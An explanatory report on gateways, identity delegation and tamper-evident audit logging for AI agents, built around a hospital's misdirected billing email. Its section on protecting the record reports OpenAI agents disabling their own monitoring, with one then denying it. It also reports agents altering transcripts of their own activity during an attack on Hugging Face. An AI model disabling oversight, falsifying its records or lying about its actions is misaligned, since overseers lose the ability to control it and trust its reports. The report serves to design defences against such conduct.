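Uber has published unusually detailed accounts of how it routes its agents' actions. Before it adopted the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each team worked out its own way to connect agents to the company's more than 10,000 internal services. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP*, a summary of a 2026 conference talk by two Uber managers, says this produced hundreds of separate integrations. Nobody had an overall view of which agents called which services.

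Uber now has a gateway for its agents' tool calls. A language model turns the technical definitions of Uber's services into descriptions that agents can use, and the owner of each service decides which tools to expose. Changes go through code review and a security scan. The gateway strips personal information from tool results, blocks agents from writing to critical services and logs the calls it lets through. More than 1,500 agents are active each month and carry out about 60,000 tasks a week.

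*Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes a separate gateway that handles traffic to outside models, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, checks for prompt injection and redacts personal data.

For calls between agents, Uber considered an external proxy but built the function into its software development kit because most of its agents already used the kit. For each step, the kit gets a new short-lived token from a central service, so that tools can identify who started the task and which agents handled it. The service issues 99 per cent of these tokens in under 40 milliseconds.

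Uber's coverage is incomplete. Teams built several agents before this system existed, and in May 2026 Uber was still moving older agent-to-agent calls onto the standard software. Until it finishes, some calls may reach the gateway without a full record of who requested them. The hospital would have the same problem with any of its 40 agents that predate its gateway.

DoorDash is a closer match for the hospital in number of calls. Its gateway handles millions of calls a week from more than 30 agents and services, while the hospital's 40 agents make 1.4 million. The two companies show that a gateway can handle this many calls. They are weaker evidence that gateways prevent harm, because both accounts come from the engineers and managers responsible, and neither company reports how many calls its gateway blocked, how many of those were legitimate or what went wrong.

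### Calls that go round the gateway

Aegis does not protect against calls made outside the software it has modified. At the hospital, a developer might leave a database password in an agent's settings, or a supplier's agent might connect to patient records through its own link. Anderson held that any program exempt from the monitor becomes part of the security system and has to meet the same standards. An agent with its own database password would therefore need as much scrutiny as the gateway.

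People also avoid a gateway that makes their work harder. Kodwani and Vlasov conclude that teams will connect directly unless the approved route is easier, so DoorDash lets teams register a new tool server in minutes without filing a ticket. Fast registration is also a security measure, because a team that waits three weeks for approval has a reason to copy a password into its agent.

The most reliable way to stop an agent from bypassing the gateway is to give only the gateway the database credential and block network connections to the database from anywhere else. The hospital can check that this works by comparing the database's log with the gateway's. Any agent query that appears only in the database's log bypassed the gateway.

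### When the gateway stops working

If all the hospital's agents depend on one gateway, a one-hour outage interrupts about 8,300 calls. Even a gateway that works 99.9 per cent of the time would fail on an average of about 200 calls a day. The hospital has to decide in advance whether the gateway should "fail open", letting calls through unchecked, or "fail closed", refusing them.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults supports failing closed, because it makes lack of access the normal state and requires a reason to permit anything. If a gateway failed open, an attacker who crashed it would switch off every rule. But if it failed closed, the same attacker could stop all 40 agents, and Saltzer and Schroeder also counted denial of use as a security violation.

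Whether a tool should keep working when the gateway fails depends on the tool. A delayed insurance email does little harm, so emails and patient searches should fail closed. The hospital could let an agent that helps nurses look up drug doses continue without the gateway, because an interruption could endanger a patient and a public drug reference contains no patient data to protect. Staff who need patient data urgently should have a manual route that doesn't depend on an agent.

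This choice is available only for tools that agents can reach without the gateway. When the gateway holds the only credential for a tool, an outage stops the call. Keeping the only credential in the gateway best prevents agents from bypassing it, but also makes an outage more disruptive, so the hospital would need a second copy of the gateway ready to take over.

### Credentials in one place, and the LiteLLM attack

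Keeping credentials in the gateway keeps them out of the agents, but anyone who breaks into the gateway may obtain them all. An attack on 24 March 2026 showed how this could happen. Attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. LiteLLM is an open-source package that developers use to call language models from their own programs or run as a gateway for model traffic.

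According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), both versions had malicious code in the gateway's server file. The code appears to have searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address outside LiteLLM's control. LiteLLM believes the attack originated in Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its release process. Anderson had warned of a similar risk in 1972, advising the Air Force to secure the environment where it produced its security software as well as the software itself.

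Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available and how often they were downloaded. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives more than 119,000 downloads over 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the most reliable, since it runs the repository and removed the packages. Neither download count measures the number of victims, because automated systems often download the same package many times.

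The attack is also limited evidence about gateways. LiteLLM says that customers who ran its official gateway image were unaffected, because the image used fixed versions of its components. Many of the downloads probably went to developers who used LiteLLM only as a library, and the three accounts don't include the number of gateways that lost credentials. The attack does show that criminals can get credential-stealing code into a gateway package. On the hospital's gateway, such code could find the credentials for every system that the 40 agents use, whereas on a developer's laptop it would find one person's passwords.

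Two of PyPI's recommendations would have protected most users. A lock file makes an installation use exact versions and verify their checksums, so a new malicious release isn't installed automatically. Hnyk found that 88 per cent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM had not restricted its version to exclude the malicious ones. PyPI also suggests waiting, for example three days, before installing any new release, which would have been long enough in this case because the malicious versions were gone within three hours.

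A waiting period should not delay urgent security fixes, including those for the gateway itself. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) studies an open-source gateway partly through the project's own security advisories. The hospital should make sure someone reads the advisories for whichever gateway it chooses.

The hospital can also limit what an attacker would get. DoorDash runs separate gateways for internal work and for services that outsiders can reach, so a break-in from the internet does not automatically expose its internal tools. The hospital could separate billing from clinical care in the same way. Short-lived credentials also help because a stolen one soon stops working, but an attacker who controls the gateway could keep requesting new ones.

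## Recording which agent did what, to which data and on whose authority

A gateway records each call as its last step in handling it. The credentials that people and agents use determine what it can record about them, and the hospital's shared service account hides most of that information.

### Whom the database log identifies

Surapani and colleagues point out that one tool call may involve four different parties: the person who asked for the task, the software that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request. In the billing example, the clerk asked for a summary, the language model chose to search by surname, the agent's platform held the service account's password and the patient database received the query. If the clerk had looked up the record herself, she would also have chosen the search terms and supplied the password, so a log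 with a single field for the user would have worked well.

With the shared account, the field correctly identifies the credential but not the agent or the clerk, so an investigator might mistake the search for routine system activity.

The hospital could instead let the agent use the clerk's own login. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation, meaning that the agent has the clerk's rights and the receiving system can't tell the agent from the clerk. The database log would wrongly show that the clerk searched by surname and opened two patients' records. After a breach, the hospital might discipline her for it.

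If each agent had a separate account, the log would at least show which agent ran the search. It still wouldn't identify the clerk, and the database still couldn't check whether she was entitled to the record.

### Putting the person and the agent in one token

RFC 8693, a proposed Internet standard by Jones and colleagues, deals with this problem. It concerns tokens, which are pieces of data, usually signed, that a program presents instead of a password. A token typically contains the identity of its subject, the system it is meant for and an expiry time.

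Under the specification, the billing agent sends two tokens to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The subject token represents the clerk, and the actor token represents the agent. The server checks both tokens and can return a new one with the clerk as subject and the agent in a separate "act" (actor) field, so the database can log both the clerk and the agent. Jones and colleagues call this delegation because the agent keeps its own identity while it uses some of the clerk's rights.

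The actor field can also hold a delegation chain, the sequence from the person who gave an instruction to the system that carried it out. Suppose the hospital moves patient searches to a separate record-search agent that serves several departments. The clerk instructs the billing agent, the billing agent requests the record from the record-search agent, and the record-search agent queries the database.

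| Link in the chain | Token is valid for | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk to billing agent | Billing agent | Clerk | None | None |
| Billing agent to record-search agent | Record-search agent | Clerk | Billing agent | None |
| Record-search agent to database | Patient database | Clerk | Record-search agent | Billing agent |

Each agent exchanges the token it received for a new one before making its own call, and the clerk remains the subject of every token. In the token that reaches the database, the actor field identifies the record-search agent and contains a second actor field identifying the billing agent. A longer chain would have more layers, with the earliest actor in the innermost one.

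Jones and colleagues require the receiving system to base its access decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. The earlier actors are listed for information only. The database could therefore refuse a clerk who doesn't work in billing. Under the specification, however, it could not let the record-search agent fetch psychiatric notes for a clinical agent but not for the billing agent. The hospital would have to apply that rule one step earlier, when the record-search agent asks the authorisation server to exchange its token. The billing agent is still the current actor at that point, so the server can refuse.

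The hospital also has to configure the server. The actor token is optional, and an agent that sends only the subject token can only impersonate the subject. Another optional field, "may_act", specifies who may act for the subject. If the clerk's token names the billing agent in that field, the server can refuse an exchange by any other agent.

Ending the clerk's access doesn't necessarily end the agent's. The exchange is a one-time event, and the specification doesn't require the server to cancel the new token when it cancels the old one. The new token lasts a minute in one of the specification's examples and an hour in another. If the clerk lost her access at noon, an agent with an hour-long token could still read records under her name at 12:30.

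Some agents run without a clerk's request. If an agent checks unpaid claims every night, the subject is the agent or the schedule, and the hospital needs to record who set up the schedule. The delegation chain also leaves out the people who configured the agent. Surapani and colleagues treat the organisation that chooses an agent's model, tools and policies as a separate layer of authority, between the user and the agent. If the billing agent searched by surname because an engineer had written a poor tool description, the names in the token wouldn't identify the engineer, but the version numbers of the agent and its policy might help to, if the hospital keeps a history of who changed them.

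None of this works unless the receiving system checks who is calling. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, a vendor's newsletter article, cites a security scan of roughly 2,000 Model Context Protocol servers, none of which had authentication. An older hospital database may accept only an account name and password, in which case the gateway would have to check the token itself, record the chain and query the database through its own account.

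Better identity controls would not have stopped the billing email. The clerk was probably entitled to read both patients' billing records, and the agent was acting for her. The token would have shown whose authority the agent was using, but the hospital would still have needed a rule limiting the agent to the patient the claim concerned.

### Delegation between organisations

Token exchange is easiest inside one organisation, where a single server can issue every token. Uber's token service works roughly this way. Suppose instead that the hospital's billing agent contacts a claims agent at the insurer, which then searches the insurer's database. The insurer has its own authorisation server, which needs a way to verify the hospital's part of the chain. The insurer also has to decide whether to copy that part into its own tokens. The hospital may not want to give the insurer its clerks' names.

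McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to classify what an actor is. In one of Jones and colleagues' examples in RFC 8693, the actor is an administrator, and in another it is a web service, but only the names reveal this. An auditor could not rely on the actor field to tell whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent had acted.

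A chain can also lose its earliest actors. The insurer's server could probably leave the hospital's agents out of its new token without violating the specification. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that no common rules exist for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a chain over several exchanges. It proposes six formats, including ones that disclose the full chain, a subset of it or only the actor. *SPICE-ACTOR-CHAINS* (2026), an earlier draft that also defines six formats, describes the same gap in systems that use the Model Context Protocol or Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents.

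All three documents are drafts, which anyone can revise or abandon. The two from April 2026 were due to expire by 1 November unless someone renewed them. Even with a finished standard, organisations would still have to decide how much of a chain to disclose. A full chain helps the other organisation's auditors, but it also reveals staff identities and internal systems. Jones and colleagues recommend putting only the minimum necessary in a token, which may mean using a pseudonym for the person. The hospital could give the insurer a code that only the hospital can match to the clerk.

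Even without a standard, the two organisations' contract could require both to log a shared request number, keep their own part of the chain for an agreed period and hand it over when asked. An investigator could then join the two parts if both organisations cooperated.

### The log entry for the misdirected email

Suppose the hospital has given each agent its own identity and started using token exchange, but its gateway still checks only the address of an outgoing email. The gateway might record the email to the insurer like this:

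| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number and time | G-7731904, 14:06:12 by the gateway's clock |
| Person | Clerk C-117 |
| Agent | Billing agent, version 5.2 |
| Delegation chain | Clerk C-117, then billing agent |
| Task | T-48213, treatment summary for claim 90551 |
| Tool | Send email |
| Arguments | Recipient: the insurer's claims desk; text: stored copy B-3391, with its hash |
| Records touched | Patient P-1047 (on the claim) and patient P-2291, both read earlier in this task |
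| Policy version | Outgoing email policy, version 14 |
| Decision | Allowed under rule 3, "recipient is an approved insurer" |
| Approver | None required under version 14 |
| Outcome | Mail server accepted the message at 14:06:13 |
| Links to other logs | Search entry G-7731866; database query Q-55120873; mail message M-20418 |

An investigator could work out most of what happened from this one entry. The clerk's instruction concerned a single claim, the agent read two patients' records, and the policy in force allowed the email because of its recipient. The investigator would open the stored copy of the email's text to confirm what the insurer received.

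The **records touched** field is harder to fill in than the others. The gateway can list the records that search tools returned during the task, but it can't determine which ones the model used in the email, so the entry would look the same if the model had ignored the second record. The field can therefore help find emails that need checking, but it can't prove a disclosure. It also contains enough information for the gateway to have stopped this email, because it lists two patient numbers for a one-patient claim.

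The approver field needs at least three possible values: a named person, "none required" and "required but not found". A blank could mean either of the last two.

The gateway should save the entry up to and including the decision before it forwards the call, then add the outcome afterwards. If the gateway crashes in between, the log will show an allowed email with no outcome, and someone can look for it in the mail server's log. If the gateway saved the whole entry at the end, it could send an email and crash before recording it.

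**Links to other logs** let an investigator match entries without relying on timestamps. The gateway can send its entry number with each database query for the database to store, or save the query number that the database returns. Without either, the investigator has only a timestamp and the name of an account that all the agents may share. The hospital's agents average 2.3 calls a second, so if the gateway and database clocks can differ by five seconds in either direction, about 23 calls fall within the ten-second window. Some of these calls don't involve the database, but the rate is probably higher than average during working hours.

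### What OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the closest thing to a common format for recording agents' activity. Tracing products that follow them use the same field names, so a hospital could collect spans from several platforms without translating each platform's fields. But the conventions cover only part of the entry above.

| Part of the hospital's entry | In OpenTelemetry's AI conventions |
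|---|---|
| Agent's identifier, name and version | Required on agent spans, but only where applicable or available |
| Task | A conversation identifier, required where available |
| Tool name | Recommended |
| Arguments and results | Off unless someone opts in |
| Records touched | No general field; a retrieval field can list documents |
| Outcome | An error type if the call fails |
| Instructing person and delegation chain | No field |
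| Policy version, decision and approver | No field |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the name of the operation, "execute tool", for a successful tool call. A span for the billing email could meet that requirement without identifying the tool, the recipient or the text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* is somewhat stricter, requiring software to record an agent's name and version when they are available. These fields don't identify the person the agent ran for.

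OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the AI-specific fields, including temperature settings, token counts and quality scores, but has none for an approval or a policy decision. TinyFish argues that the conventions are written for readers who are looking for bugs. The list supports that view, since almost every field would help a developer explain a slow, expensive or failed run.

OpenTelemetry's defaults on content are sensible for that purpose. Its conventions advise against capturing prompts and outputs by default, because they are often large and may be sensitive. For production systems that handle sensitive data, the conventions recommend storing content elsewhere and putting a reference in the span, so that different people can have access to each. The hospital's entry handles the text of the email this way. However, OpenTelemetry has not yet documented a common way to write such references.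 It also advises that software upload content even for spans that sampling discards, which could leave the hospital with a stored email and no span that explains it.

The hospital can add its own fields for the person, the chain, the policy and the approver, but another organisation's tools won't recognise them, which matters most when an agent's work crosses organisations. The existing names may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still marked them as in development and had not officially released them by 21 August. A hospital that builds an archive on these conventions should store their version number with every entry.

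### Why the agent's own account is not enough

After the insurer's complaint, someone will probably ask the billing agent what it did. The answer is a participant's account, and it may be fluent and correct. But the model generates it from whatever text it has at the time, and nothing ensures that this text matches what the tools did. Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that such an explanation is worth very little in a dispute, where people first ask who authorised the action, within what limits, and what happened.

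A saved transcript is better evidence than a later summary because the agent's software writes it during the run. But anything that controls that software can change or omit entries, and the software can also leave things out without interference, as SWE-agent did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that agents in that July 2026 incident altered transcripts of their own earlier activities.

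The gateway is a better place to make the record because it can log every call it handles and the agent can't write to that log. Neely describes a ServiceNow demonstration in which an agent could make refunds of under $25. An $18 refund went through, and a check outside the model stopped a $40 one. The check recorded the refusal, regardless of what the model might later have written about the request.

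This separation costs money and effort, and Neely thinks it would be excessive for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings. Neely thinks a formal record becomes necessary once an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. That test is too narrow for a hospital. The billing agent's task was to draft a summary, and it caused a breach without spending anything. A hospital should also keep an outside record for any agent that can read patient data or send messages beyond the organisation.

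The agent's explanation of its actions can still save an investigator time. If the agent says it searched by surname because the database had rejected the patient number, the investigator can check the gateway's log for a failed search a few seconds earlier. Finding one makes the explanation more plausible. If there isn't one, either the explanation is wrong or the gateway missed a call, and the investigator needs to follow up both possibilities.

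### The gap in Microsoft Copilot's audit log

A record made outside the model can also be incomplete. In 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of Pistachio, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to an organisation's files, could give users information from a file without the access appearing in the audit log. Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's quiet flaw exposes audit log failures* notes that the problem came up by chance and required no complex exploit.

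Microsoft fixed the fault on 17 August 2025 and rated it "important" but decided not to notify customers, according to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*. The gap may have lasted a long time, since heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of an AI start-up, had already described errors in this logging at a security conference in August 2024. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records no specific harm from the flaw, but this offers limited reassurance because the log would have lacked evidence of any misuse.

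A hospital that used Copilot during that period could have found the gap only by comparing the audit log with a second record, such as one kept by the file store.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, had a separate logging problem. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025 the product did not log four types of administrative event, including some changes to an agent's sharing, authentication and logging settings. Microsoft restored the missing entries by 5 October. Logging of two of the four types later became unreliable again, and was still unreliable when Datadog published in March 2026.

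Changes to settings are easy to forget when planning an audit trail because they are not tool calls and don't pass through a gateway, but they can matter more than any single call. If someone switches off an agent's logging and the platform doesn't record the change, an investigator who finds a week with no log entries can't tell whether the agent was idle. The hospital should send administrative changes to the same archive as its agents' calls. It should also repeat its checks after a supplier's repair, as Datadog did.

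### Whether to store the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and a stored copy may explain a choice that no other field explains. The log entry shows that the billing agent read two records, and the search entry would show that it searched by surname. Neither would show whether the model overlooked the patient number, judged it wrong or followed an unclear tool description, and each of these problems needs a different fix. The hospital has to save the reasoning at the time because it can't reliably recreate it later.

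Investigators have already found such records useful. METR, which evaluates AI systems, read the stored reasoning of OpenAI's agents to learn why they had joined the attack on Hugging Face, as Forlini reports. OpenAI gave METR the raw reasoning, but a hospital that uses a model through an outside company may receive only a summary or nothing. It should find out what it will receive before relying on this evidence.

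The main argument against logging a model's reasoning is that it is the model's own account and may not match what produced the action. Someone who reads "I have confirmed that both records belong to the claimant" may trust that sentence too much, even though the patient numbers in the next field contradict it. Reasoning text also tends to repeat whatever the model has just read, including diagnoses, and may contain guesses about a patient that would never appear in a medical record.

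On balance, the hospital should keep an agent's reasoning when it is available, but no compliance rule should depend on it. The hospital should store the reasoning separately from the log entries and for a much shorter time. Ninety days would cover most complaints that arrive promptly, and the hospital could keep the reasoning for a particular task longer as soon as someone reported a problem.

### Logs as a second store of patient data

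If the hospital logs everything, its record of the billing email will contain at least four copies of the second patient's details: in the search result, the prompt that passed the result to the model, the model's reply and the arguments of the email tool. These copies would remain for as long as the hospital keeps the log, even if the insurer deleted its copy the same day.

Such a log could become more sensitive than the systems it covers. The patient database has access rules for each kind of record, but a person who can search the log may be able to read billing details, psychiatric notes and test results in one place. At 200,000 calls a day, the hospital would accumulate about 438 million entries in six years. If an outside company hosts the tracing software, the hospital also discloses all this data to that company.

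The rule about the claim depends on patient numbers, so rather than omit them, the hospital could replace each one with a random code and keep the table matching codes to patients elsewhere. An auditor could still see that the claim concerned one patient and the agent read the records of two, without learning who either was. Only an investigator with a reason to contact the patients would need the table. Someone could reverse a plain hash by hashing guessed patient numbers until one matched, but guessing doesn't work against a random code.

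A colleague may still recognise someone from an entry with a code, a date, a clinic and an insurer. Free text is riskier because search terms and even error messages can contain a name. The hospital should keep free text in the separate content store, limit who can open it and log each time someone does.

Staff have a privacy interest too. The entries show what each clerk asked for and when, so a manager could use them to measure how fast people work. The hospital should decide in advance whether to allow this, because clerks who expect to be measured may avoid the approved agents.

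### How much storage the log needs

An entry like the one for the billing email takes up about 4 KB if it refers to content stored elsewhere. With the prompts, tool results and reasoning included, 60 KB is a reasonable assumption, though an agent that reads long documents could need far more. The calculation is the number of calls a day, multiplied by the size of an entry and the number of days:

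- 200,000 × 4 KB = 0.8 GB a day, or about 1.75 TB in six years
- 200,000 × 60 KB = 12 GB a day, or about 26 TB in six years

Six years is the cautious choice for a US hospital, because lawyers may disagree about whether the law requires keeping logs that long. Even the larger amount would fit on one or two large hard drives, so raw storage is a weak reason for keeping poor records. The total cost is likely to be higher, because the hospital also needs spare copies and a searchable index, and some tracing products charge by the volume of data they take in.

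The hospital could keep the 4 KB entries for six years and the remaining 56 KB of content for 90 days. The content would take up about 1 TB at any time, bringing the total to roughly 2.8 TB after six years. That is about a tenth of the full log's size, and it leaves far less patient data for someone to steal.

Outgoing messages should be an exception, because the hospital may have to establish, long after the 90 days end, exactly what it disclosed. If 2 per cent of calls, or 4,000 a day, send something outside the hospital, keeping all 60 KB of each for the full six years would add only about half a terabyte. The text of the billing email would still be available if the insurer noticed the second patient's details a year later.

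## Protecting the record from alteration and loss

A log kept for six years is useful as evidence only if people can trust that nobody has changed it. Suppose the billing email leads to a lawsuit, and the hospital produces a log showing that the agent read only one patient's record. The second patient's lawyer will ask how anyone can tell whether that is the original log.

Several things could have happened to it:

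- An administrator edited an entry, for example to remove the second patient's number.
- An agent with broad permissions deleted entries or turned logging off.
- Someone cut off the newest entries, or a crash lost them.
- The hospital showed one version of the log to the insurer and another to a regulator.
- The entry was false when the gateway wrote it, or the gateway never wrote one.

### Storage that agents can add to but not change

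The simplest defence is append-only storage, where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. If the gateway writes to such storage, neither a clerk nor the billing agent can remove the record of the search that returned two patients. However, whoever runs the storage may be able to reconfigure or replace it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. The hospital can reduce this problem by keeping the log in a separate account, run by people who don't run the agents.

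Append-only storage also doesn't help if someone turns logging off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened the monitoring of their own work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents were doing ordinary engineering tasks and treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. One of them then denied what it had done. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

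*OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a gap in how it enforced monitoring on workloads its agents launch. OpenAI has since instructed its automated reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload, and to terminate workloads that fall short.

The agents in these incidents could change the software around them. The billing agent can only look up claims, search for patients and send email, so the incidents are more relevant to an agent that maintains the hospital's systems or sets up other agents. Such an agent should be able to add log entries, but not to change what the gateway logs, how long the storage keeps it or who receives alerts. Telling the agent to leave logging on is not enough, since OpenAI's agents had considered whether to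 keep the safeguards and weakened them anyway. The platform should switch on logging for every new agent, even if the agent that launched it requested otherwise. A separate system should alert someone if an agent's log entries stop while the patient database is still receiving its queries.

### Linking entries with a hash chain

A hash chain makes edits detectable. It uses a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any content into a 32-byte code. The gateway calculates the hash of each new entry from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash:

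h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h_0.

Suppose an administrator deletes the second patient's number, P-2291, from the middle entry of a three-entry log. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original content | Stored hash | Hash recalculated after the edit |
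|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk C-117 starts task T-48213 | 4b9d | 4b9d |
| 2 | Search returns P-1047 and P-2291 | a07e | 61c2 |
| 3 | Agent emails the insurer | e35f | 0d84 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds that entries 2 and 3 no longer match their stored hashes. Replacing a07e with 61c2 would not hide the edit, because the gateway calculated e35f from a07e. But if the administrator also replaced e35f with a recalculated hash, the three entries would form a valid chain, and only someone with an independent copy of e35f would notice the edit. A program could do the same for a whole day's log in seconds.

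*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes controls on AI agents that design genetic material, says that its hash chain detects accidental corruption and tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by an administrator. It also supports calculating the chain with a secret key, so someone who can write to the storage but doesn't have the key can't recalculate the hashes.

The gateway must also convert each entry to a fixed format before hashing it. Reordering an entry's fields changes its hash, so moving the log to a new system could look like tampering. A standard called canonical JSON avoids this by fixing the order of fields and how numbers and text are written.

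### When the newest entries disappear

Cutting entries off the end of a chain leaves a valid chain, because every remaining link is intact. If the administrator deletes entry 3 above, the log contains a search but no email. To detect this, an auditor needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source.

A crash can have the same effect. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether agents' tool calls may run and records each decision in a hash chain. Shaw set the database to confirm each write before it reached the disk, which is faster, and then killed the database. Five runs lost seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run, yet every chain still verified. The hospital's gateway could release an email in this way and have no record of it. Shaw also cites a language-model gateway whose first audit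 queue saved records asynchronously and silently lost data in production.

The remedy is to save the entry to disk before answering, and to refuse the call if the save fails. Shaw tested this design with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full storage. In 70 runs with 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the chain.

This design limits how many calls the service can handle. One customer's chain sustained a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99 per cent of them within half a second, although the rate fell to 19.4 in the worst of five repetitions. The hospital averages 2.3 calls a second, so it would have room for busy periods. The throughput figures come from a single laptop, so the hospital would need to test its own equipment.

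Saving first also produces entries for calls that may never have run. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests had a recorded decision but got no answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the client's two-second deadline. An "allowed" entry with no recorded outcome therefore doesn't prove that an email was sent.

### Signatures and receipts

A digital signature takes a private key to create, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the gateway signs each hash, the insurer can verify that the entries came from the gateway. An administrator without the private key can't rewrite the chain unnoticed, so the hospital should keep that key in a device or service that the log's administrators don't control. Signatures don't reveal entries missing from the end of the log, but if the hospital shows people two contradictory versions, valid signatures on both prove that the holder of the key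 signed both.

The language model should never have access to the key used to create receipts for its tool calls. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools uses a secret key to create a receipt for each call, with hashes of its input and output. Without the key, the model can't forge a receipt for a search that never happened. Checking a receipt requires the same key, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. The receipts are therefore adequate inside the hospital but not in a dispute with the insurer.

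*Notarized Agents* (2026) instead proposes that the service receiving a call should sign the receipt. The insurer's system could sign a receipt for the billing email, giving the hospital evidence its own staff could not have produced themselves. A receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create. It occupies 467 bytes however long the email is, because it contains only hashes of the content. It would be difficult to persuade insurers and other outside organisations to issue receipts.

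### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

Suppose the hospital wants to show the second patient's lawyer one log entry and prove that it belongs to that day's log. With a hash chain alone, the lawyer would have to recalculate the chain using every later entry, including entries about other patients.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The gateway hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With four entries A, B, C and D, it combines the hashes of A and B, and those of C and D, then combines the two results. To prove that C belongs, the hospital supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The lawyer recalculates the root from these and compares it with the original. If anyone has changed C, the roots differ.

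Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof:

- A day's 200,000 entries need 18 hashes, because 2^17 is 131,072 and 2^18 is 262,144. At 32 bytes each, that is 576 bytes.
- A year's 73 million entries need 27 hashes, because 2^26 is about 67 million and 2^27 is about 134 million. That is 864 bytes.

A similar proof can show that today's log begins with last month's entries, unchanged. But an administrator who rewrites the entries can also rebuild the tree, so these proofs reveal the change only if the auditor has a reliable copy of the original root.

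### Giving the root to someone outside the hospital

The hospital can protect the root by regularly sending it to an outside party, which is called anchoring. The root reveals nothing about patients, but any later change to the entries it covers would produce a different root. Entries added since the last root remain exposed, up to about 8,300 of them if the hospital sends a root every hour, or about 140 if it sends one every minute. The outside party should raise an alarm when a root is late, since the hospital could otherwise delay sending it until someone had altered the log.

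In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested these defences by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions. The hash chain caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed the last entry, which had no later entry to expose the change. Adding Merkle trees caught all ten. Only anchoring detected a forked log, in which two versions share a beginning and then diverge, because each version is valid on its own. The tampering was easier to detect than a real attack by an administrator, who could recalculate the whole hash chain so that it missed changes at every position.

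| Threat | Append-only storage | Hash chain | Signatures | Root held outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator edits an entry | Prevents it if someone else runs the storage | Detects it unless the administrator recalculates the chain | Detect it unless the administrator can use the key | Detects it once the root is outside |
| Agent deletes earlier entries | Prevents it | Detects it unless the agent can recalculate the chain | Detect it unless the agent can use the key | Detects it once the root is outside |
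| Agent turns logging off | No | No | No | No, though a missing root may be a warning |
| Newest entries disappear | Prevents deletion, but not loss before saving | No | No | Detects it up to the last root |
| Hospital shows different versions | No | No | Prove it if readers compare versions | Detects it if readers check the same list of roots |
| Entry is false or missing from the start | No | No | No | No |

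The hospital could use a timestamp authority as the outside party. The authority signs the root together with the date, so the hospital can't pass off a later rewrite as the original. *Mandato* (2026) proposes this for agents' logs and notes that, in the EU, timestamps from an officially qualified provider carry a legal presumption of integrity. But the hospital could have two different logs timestamped and show one to the insurer and the other to a regulator.

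A second custodian, such as the hospital's auditor, could prevent this by accepting only one root for each period and giving everyone the same list. It could also keep an encrypted copy of the log so that the hospital could recover lost entries. The hospital can't recover entries from a timestamp or from a root on a public blockchain, a shared database that many independent computers maintain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five options and argue that only a public blockchain doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. They did not test the alternatives. Some prior agreement is still necessary, because readers have to know which blockchain account belongs to the hospital, and the hospital has to supply the entries themselves. A blockchain also gives only the latest time an entry could have been created. Brömme adds that roots may appear on it in a different order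 from the events.

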